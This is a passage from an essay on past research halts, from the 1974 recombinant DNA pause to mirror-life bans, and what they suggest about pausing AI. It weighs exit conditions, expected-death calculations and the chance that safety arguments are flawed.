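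This is the closest any halt has come to matching restrictions to the level of risk. The participants admitted that estimating the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they asked for stricter protection at the start and regular reassessment.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in July 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Congress considered legislation but passed none. This made the rules easier to loosen, because the NIH could change its guidelines without a new law.

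NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe a December 1978 revision that suggested moving the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Over the next few years NIH exempted some types of experiments from review, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. By 1982 the committee that advised NIH on the guidelines was running short of work, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts, and it soon agreed to oversee gene transfer into human patients instead.

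Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them. Researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Maxine Singer had helped to organise Asilomar, so they were not neutral judges of its success, but they gave the pause little credit for preventing a disaster. They thought the scientists who had seen no danger in 1974 had been right, but that the pause had helped to build public support for a measured approach and to avoid restrictive national laws.

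Critics have seen that second benefit as a motive. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, reports that the participants included a few lawyers and only one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. She asks whether the scientists were trying to prevent stricter regulation by others. Governments were dealing with biological weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

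Asilomar is a good model for dangers that people can learn about by proceeding carefully. If an early experiment had caused an outbreak, people could have tightened the rules again. NIH loosened its guidelines partly because years of experiments had gone well, but a safe record is poor evidence about a risk of extinction. The weakened bacteria are a better precedent for such a risk, because scientists could test them in advance, as Stich recommended.

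### Bird flu and other dangerous pathogens

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses. Other scientists feared that an accident, or someone copying the method, could start a pandemic that killed millions.

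On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Surveillance and vaccine work continued. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments and scientists discuss how to proceed. They did not name a safety standard that would end the pause.

Governments had not agreed on rules after 60 days, so the researchers kept waiting. In January 2013, 40 flu researchers, again including Fouchier and Kawaoka, declared the pause over in countries that had settled the conditions for the work. They kept it in place for the United States and for projects it funded abroad, because American officials were still working on their policy, which they published the following month. The pause was planned for two months but lasted a year, mainly because the researchers had chosen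 its length without knowing how long governments would take.

A broader halt followed in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories. The government stopped funding new work that could make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous, a kind of gain-of-function research. It also asked researchers to suspend current projects voluntarily, though NIH later let some of them continue. Funding would resume once the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy, rather than on a fixed date.

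Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 100,000. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of work on such flu viruses in one laboratory had between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplied by the possible death toll, that came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. At that level of risk, hardly any benefit could justify the experiments. Fouchier pointed to the safeguards in his own laboratory and calculated that a dangerous accident there would happen less than once in billions of years, which would make the danger negligible.

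The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months, without settling this disagreement. The Department of Health and Human Services had met the exit condition by adopting a procedure for reviewing risky projects before funding them. The procedure let officials decide case by case, and they could have had it much sooner if drafting it had been urgent.

The issue returned after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government replaced its existing policy. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus. It also ended funding for such work in countries including China and Iran, with no date for resuming it. Officials had 120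 days to write the new policy, but they missed the September 2025 deadline. By then NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis.

The size of the possible harm had some effect on how broad the pathogen halts were. Officials stopped work on viruses that might cause a pandemic and left most other microbiology alone, even though ordinary laboratory accidents are more common. But none of the halts lasted longer because millions of people might die. Each lasted until rules were written, or was still in place while they were being written.

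### Human cloning

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a law against cloning a child. The one objection its members agreed on was that the procedure was unsafe. Because safety could improve, they wanted the law to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), by contrast, all members of the President's Council on Bioethics favoured a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. They also thought it was unsafe, since many cloned animals died or were born with serious defects. But they believed it would be wrong even if it were safe, because it could turn having a child into something like manufacturing one and confuse the child's identity and family relationships. Evidence that the technique had become safer would not answer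 these objections, so the ban needed no exit condition.

The Council's members disagreed about a second use of cloning, in which medical researchers would create embryos and destroy them within days to obtain stem cells. Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium on this work, while seven wanted it to proceed under regulation. The report gave the arguments for each form of restriction, including a permanent ban, which some of the ten would have preferred.

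Supporters of the moratorium argued that four years would allow more public debate and show whether scientists could get similar cells without cloned embryos. They also thought good regulations would be harder to design once laboratories were doing the work and had an interest in continuing. Stopping the creation of cloned embryos would also help enforce the other ban, because nobody would have one to implant. Members who favoured regulation replied that the moratorium would make sick people wait for treatments and that rules could prevent misuse.

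Congress adopted neither recommendation. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill banning both uses, but the Senate did not. Since 1996, however, a clause in an annual spending law has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The clause formally lasts one year, but Congress has kept renewing it, so the restriction has lasted many times longer than the four years the Council proposed.

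Events partly supported the Council's reason for waiting. In 2006, the year a four-year moratorium would have ended, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Researchers did the same with human cells in 2007, and much of the demand for cloned embryos disappeared. But Yamanaka relied on findings from animal cloning and embryonic stem cell research. A ban broad enough to stop that research as well might have delayed this alternative to cloned embryos.

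Many countries still prohibit cloning to produce a child. Researchers in Shanghai cloned two monkeys in 2018, but no serious movement to lift the bans followed. The bans have been easy to keep because very few people want a cloned child and there are other ways to have children. The comparison with AI is weak in this respect, since companies and governments expect enormous gains from more capable systems.

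### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, and the resulting children can pass those changes on. A mistake could harm a child and the child's descendants, and critics also fear that parents would use it to choose their children's traits. But an edit would spread only as families grew, so people would have generations to notice a problem, and the harm could be lasting without being very large.

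Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should even consider it without clear medical value and "absolute assurance of complete safety". No experiments could provide such assurance, so this condition, taken literally, would have made the ban permanent. Berg and Singer themselves opposed bans on genetic research in general.

New gene-editing tools made the question urgent. In December 2015, a summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and many of his colleagues decided that the summit's statement of principle had been too weak.

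In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to make a child. For an initial period, perhaps five years, no country would allow it. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, studied the medical and ethical issues, and found broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue. The proposal combined a fixed period with conditions for ending the ban, so it would not lapse automatically when the period ended.

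In May 2025, three organisations that support gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies. This was twice the length proposed in 2019, although nobody thought the possible harm had doubled. Most of these groups' members work on treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, so they would lose little from the moratorium and could lose a great deal if another scandal turned the public against their field.

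National laws already restrict the practice more than either proposal would. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 used a clause in an annual spending law to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. A House subcommittee dropped the clause from a draft in 2019, but legislators restored it a few weeks later.

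He Jiankui's experiment shows why a ban needs stricter enforcement when the possible harm is larger. He broke a widely accepted rule, and the direct danger was limited to three children. The rule still largely worked, because hardly anyone else broke it. A ban with the same record would have failed if a single violation could cause extinction.

### How long halts last

Two collections of past restraint suggest that holding back from a promising technology is not unusual. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than most people assume, and that they underestimate it partly because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected "resisted technological temptations", cases where people slowed or gave up a technology despite apparent reasons to pursue it. These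 cases are counterexamples to the claim that people always build whatever they can.

We can't use either collection to estimate how often halts last, because both were compiled by looking for examples of restraint. That estimate would require a list of every halt that people seriously attempted, including those that collapsed within weeks. The halts in the table are also well known, and most come from American biology.

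| Halt | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | When scientists understood or could contain the hazards | Most work resumed after seven months, and some experiments remained off limits |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | After 60 days | Lasted a year |
| US funding for gain-of-function work, 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy | Lasted three years and two months |
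| US funding for gain-of-function work, 2025 | When the government adopted a new policy, due in 120 days | Continued after the deadline |
| US review of heritable editing trials, 2015 | After one year, unless renewed | Congress kept renewing it |
| Cloning a child, in many countries | None | Remains in force |

None of the halts with a planned date or deadline ended on time, which lends some support to the worry that a short pause on AI would keep being extended, as Germany's pause on nuclear power was. But three pauses did end, each after researchers or officials had produced safety rules. The restrictions that have lasted longest rest at least partly on moral objections, which new rules do not remove. An AI pause might resemble either group, since some supporters want better safety evidence and others object to the technology itself.

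It is also hard to tell whether the halts worked. Sundaram writes that scientists observed the 1974 pause "as far as it is possible to know", a sensible qualification because a researcher who broke it would have had good reason to keep quiet. The absence of a disaster could mean either that the pause prevented one or that the research was harmless from the start. Later experience with recombinant DNA suggests that the research was harmless. There is no comparable evidence for the bird flu experiments, since relatively few laboratories have done them.

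For the same reason, these cases cannot show that narrow or temporary halts would be enough for an existential risk. They show that people can agree on such halts quickly, and that scientists sometimes propose them before governments do.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026, reports emerged of a halt to one narrow kind of AI research. Cryptography relies on very hard mathematical problems to protect bank payments, private messages and much else on the internet. Someone who found an efficient way to solve those problems could steal money and secrets on a huge scale. This would be an economic and security disaster, but it is hard to see how it would cause human extinction.

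According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, dates the instruction to mid-November. Faisal also summarises a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to pause such research. Any further work was to be left to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

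VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies had not broken commonly used encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies' researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online. The companies announced no pause and said that the public was in no immediate danger from the research. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate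 research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026), CyberScoop interpreted this as opposition to restricting such research by American companies, and noted that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards.

The NSA then disputed claims that it had asked for a pause, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

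A pause on bird flu experiments removes one way for a dangerous virus to come into existence, but a pause in this research would leave in place existing weaknesses in cryptography that anyone with good enough AI might find. If foreign researchers are close to the same discoveries, a pause by American companies mostly deprives defenders of a warning. If foreign researchers could get the methods only by stealing them, either a pause or much better security would protect people.

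The reports give no end date or exit condition, but an obvious condition would be that most organisations have switched to newer encryption standards. These rest on different mathematics, and the companies' statement says the weaknesses do not affect them. After the switch, breaking the old encryption would do much less damage, although spies could still read old messages they had recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and governments may take years longer, so a pause that lasted until the danger had mostly passed could not be short.

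The discoveries have already sped up that change. According to VandeHei, they prompted the NSA to issue a public warning sooner than even the companies expected. A pause that began before anyone found the weaknesses would have delayed the warning too.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The scientists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012 published what they were stopping and why, so other researchers could argue with them and see when the pause ended. Outsiders can't check whether a secret halt is narrow, whether the companies are observing it, or whether the reason for it still applies.

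## Research halts considered because of possible extinction

During the Second World War, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, and half a century later others worried that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Both times physicists calculated that the danger was negligible, and the work went on. Since 2024, biologists have called for a ban on creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. The ban they want has no end date, but it is narrow, so Crawford's rule would allow it.

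### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear bomb's heat could make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse into helium. The fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, and people feared that this would continue until it consumed the whole atmosphere, according to Hackaday (2023). Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and because nitrogen makes up most of the air, it became the main worry.

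Teller and two other physicists, Konopinski and Marvin, compared the energy that very hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the most dangerous assumption. Their argument had four steps:

1. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.
2. The gain comes mainly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how often these collisions cause fusion, so the physicists assumed that it happens whenever two nuclei touch.
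3. The loss comes from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the next region.
4. At every temperature, the loss is greater than the gain, so the air cools and the reaction dies out.

The margin of safety shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and at the highest temperatures the energy losses exceeded the gains by only a small factor. But only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to such temperatures. Even then, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, which would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres. The three physicists added that an explosion of that size might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through radioactive contamination.

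They did not claim complete certainty. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) points out that they allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

They wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, although popular accounts often date their report to before the test. Physicists had reached the main conclusion earlier. According to Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that physicists already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether Trinity would wipe out all life.

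Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, may have set a risk threshold for halting the bomb tests. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped them if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. He supposedly told her that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Buck also quoted him as saying that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity.

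Kent doubts that anyone calculated such a figure, because the physicists' report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent thinks Compton probably gave the figure and considered a risk of that size just about acceptable in wartime.

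The world's population in 1945 was about 2.3 billion, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. That is far fewer than the tens of millions who died in the war, but the comparison ignores future generations, whose loss Parfit would have counted as most of the harm. If the calculated risk had been too high under Compton's rule, the result would have been a narrow ban with no end date. The bomb project would have ended, but physicists could still have built reactors and studied nuclei.

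### Strangelets

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people asked whether it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce strangelets.

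Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. Kent lists the conditions necessary for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable, and negatively charged strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would have to make one, and it would have to survive slowing down in the surrounding material. It would then have to fuse with one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet.

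Physicists generally accepted the theoretical arguments against the first three of these conditions. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson called it "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could create strangelets, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), but they wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" would not calm people's fears of a total disaster. Physicists therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theories of strange matter.

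Evidence that colliders are safe comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon, the Earth and the stars for billions of years, often at much higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could start a runaway reaction, the Moon should no longer exist. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used similar reasoning against the fear that a collider might make the vacuum of space collapse into a different state, destroying everything in it.

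The comparison with the Moon is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target there, so any strangelet it made would fly off at great speed and might break up before it could do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so any strangelet they made could move slowly. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars in explosions that would look like supernovae. From the number of supernovae that astronomers observe, the group calculated that RHIC had less than a two-in-100-million chance of destroying the Earth during its planned ten years.

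### Kent's calculation

Physicists described this limit as safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the number of people who would die:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

A two-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the US government would clearly never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The table applies the same calculation to other limits. Brookhaven's own reviewers produced the limits based on the Moon, and gave several because they were unsure how strangelets would behave.

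| Evidence for the limit | Highest probability of catastrophe over ten years | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Number of supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

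These are upper limits, and Kent emphasised that the true risk might be zero. The Moon's survival rules out a large risk but not a tiny one. He objected that physicists had treated the limits as sufficient proof of safety. The CERN group wrote that people could safely run the collider for 500 million years. Over that period, a limit of two in 100 million per decade adds up to a probability limit of one, which does not rule out near-certain destruction. The head of the CERN group replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

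Kent then compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept an annual risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. If people tolerate no more expected deaths from a collider than from a waste site, the collider's annual chance of destroying the world must be below about one in 10¹⁵. The limit from supernovae is about two million times higher. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, counting future lives lowers the acceptable probability by another factor of ten million.

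Kent responded to the objection that such strict limits would stop progress. He argued that physicists could have lowered the limit substantially by doing more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments before running the collider at full power. He wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and experts with no stake in it to help assess the risk. This would have temporarily halted one experiment, and physicists could plausibly have met the condition for ending the halt.

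Others argue that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones people already face. An asteroid ten kilometres wide has about a one-in-100-million chance of hitting the Earth in any year, which is five times the yearly limit from supernovae. But people can avoid the collider's risk completely, unlike the asteroid's, by leaving the machine off. Accepting every experiment less dangerous than an asteroid would also let the total risk grow, as Taleb and colleagues warned.

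After Kent criticised their reassuring descriptions of the limits, Brookhaven's reviewers withdrew those descriptions and relied instead on the theoretical arguments. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never asked the government to reconsider its approval. The collider began running in 2000, and in 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

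Kent's calculation takes the physicists' limits as correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens if the reasoning behind such a limit contains a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound, so that ¬A means it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report provides only P(X | A).

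Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed. If the chance of catastrophe would be one in 1,000 with a flawed report, the total risk is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues thought one in 1,000 was, if anything, an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. A statistical study of medical journals had estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent.

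In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere was less vulnerable to this sort of mistake, because the physicists who made it had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react.

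The collider argument, on which the physicists who approved RHIC had partly relied, was flawed because survivors would see no past catastrophes even in a universe where they were common. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form. They put the risk below one in a trillion per year, or fewer than 0.01 expected deaths annually, so the collider was probably very safe.

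The same method produces a demanding test for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was about to start in 2008. If people will accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and they wanted people from several disciplines to analyse the risk further.

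The greater fear about the LHC was that it would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Established physics implies that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would already have captured many of them without harm. And if black holes could last and lose their charge, they would either need longer to consume the Earth than it will exist, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because several arguments are less likely to all fail than a single one is.

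*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, that figure adds almost nothing, because the chance of a mistake is enormously larger. Kent had already written in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the whole world is at stake. He suggested that a separate group of experts try to find flaws in the case for safety.

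The least certain term in the formula is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in the proof that a bridge will stand doesn't usually mean that the bridge will fall. Similarly, an error in counting supernovae wouldn't affect the theoretical reasons for doubting strangelets, so the remaining risk could be far below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues could reply that somebody still has to argue that the risk is that low and let others check the argument. The formula therefore supports delaying an experiment until independent experts have reviewed its safety, which might take months or a few years.

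The possibility of human extinction doesn't support a permanent ban on every experiment that anyone can connect with the end of the world. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. They replied, much as Stich had, that *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the debate about improbable disasters to AI and argues that the objection hardly matters there, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

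CERN did not wait for the wider review, and the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010.

### Mirror life

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Evolution works in small steps and could not flip every molecule at once, so it can't produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

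In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose key molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had hoped to create such bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains why immune systems might miss a mirror bacterium. Immune cells recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. They also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

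Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small injuries or the gut lining, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed their host. They wouldn't need to be adapted to humans, so the same strain might infect many species of animals and plants.

Mirror bacteria might also thrive outdoors. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so mirror versions could too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They gave no probability and did not predict extinction.

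They doubted that safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and a malicious person could fairly easily engineer them not to need it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They recommended that governments and institutions forbid research with that goal and that funders refuse to pay for it. This conditional ban puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create such an organism. An entreaty that scientists and others signed at a 2025 conference at Asilomar would allow such work only if future research shows "convincingly" that mirror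 life would not pose severe risks, Think Global Health reports. This condition is stricter because a risk can be severe without being extraordinary.

Researchers can look for some of this evidence without building a mirror bacterium, much as Stich suggested for recombinant DNA. Paul-Enguerrand Fady helped run computer simulations at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, which suggested that few existing antibiotics would work. Fady wants laboratories to test next whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). If such experiments showed that immune systems cope well, the case for the ban would weaken. But the ban could last for a very long time if they showed that immune systems miss the bacteria, or if nobody could find out how mirror bacteria would behave in the wild.

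### Responses since the warning

Before 2024, governments funded research on mirror life. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

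Most of the restraint has been voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not support such research. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but there was still no sign of one in February 2026. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not acted.

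The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has since called for a global forum to define "red lines" before mirror life becomes feasible. According to *Mirror-image life*, Chinese and American policy institutes have jointly stated that nobody should ever create such organisms. This goes further than the *Science* paper, which would allow mirror life if evidence showed it was safe. The research organisation RAND has considered a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published on 17 November 2026, still describes the policy discussions as emerging (Glickstein, 2026).

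Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. The chemical biologist Ratmir Derda says that some living things already use mirror-image sugars and that the human body has evolved to detect them, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. A mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do on their own. The chemist Derek Lowe is not worried about current research because mirror organisms are so far off, but he suggests setting tripwires for the future. Neither view is a reason to create mirror bacteria now, and both matter more for deciding which other research to stop.

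### Which earlier steps to stop

A ban on the finished mirror organism might come too late, because someone with all the parts could assemble it quickly and in secret. Adamala and colleagues therefore also wanted to prevent anyone from making two precursors: a full mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of mirror DNA's building blocks. But they opposed new restrictions on the mirror proteins and nucleic acids that researchers use to develop drugs, and on most attempts to build ordinary cells from non-living parts.

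Most people in the debate accept that distinction. The UN advisory board considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, according to the United Nations University. But some work falls between the two. Researchers have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA and RNA. The next example is a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins just as an ordinary ribosome makes a cell's proteins. Nobody had built one at the time of the 2024 warning, Drew Endy, one of its signatories, told Science Friday.

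The biologist Ting Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, is the main defender of this work. He expects a mirror ribosome to greatly speed up the discovery of mirror drugs, which break down slowly in the body and provoke a milder immune response. The simplified ribosome could make only fairly small proteins, of perhaps 300 amino acids. His group took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported by then. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components, some of which biologists have not yet described.

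Zhu compares restrictions at this stage to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He instead proposes a checkpoint, the moment when researchers first assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Nobody has done this, and building a mirror cell from scratch would be much harder, so he thinks governments would still have time to act after that checkpoint. He agrees that scientists should not create dangerous organisms of either handedness.

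An advantage of the checkpoint is that everyone would probably hear about it. But it leaves enough time only if mirror components remain slow and expensive to make, and a working mirror ribosome would make many of them faster and cheaper to produce. If Zhu's research succeeded before anyone reached the checkpoint, the time between the first ordinary cell and the first mirror cell could be much shorter than he expects.

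Participants in a workshop at the US National Academies suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. They worried that adding one to a PURE system, a mixture of purified components that makes proteins outside a cell, might lead to a system that copies itself. Fady would also prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if researchers never put one into a living organism or synthetic cell. The same ribosome would work in either setting, so enforcing this limit would depend on trusting or monitoring everyone who had one.

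Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of frameworks that try to anticipate every danger (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). A ban on building a mirror ribosome would be a clear line, because researchers can tell whether they have built one. It would sacrifice more benefits than a ban on building a mirror genome, since a mirror ribosome could help produce medicines. The loss might still be modest, because chemists can already make short mirror molecules without one, though more slowly.

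### What makes a narrow ban sufficient

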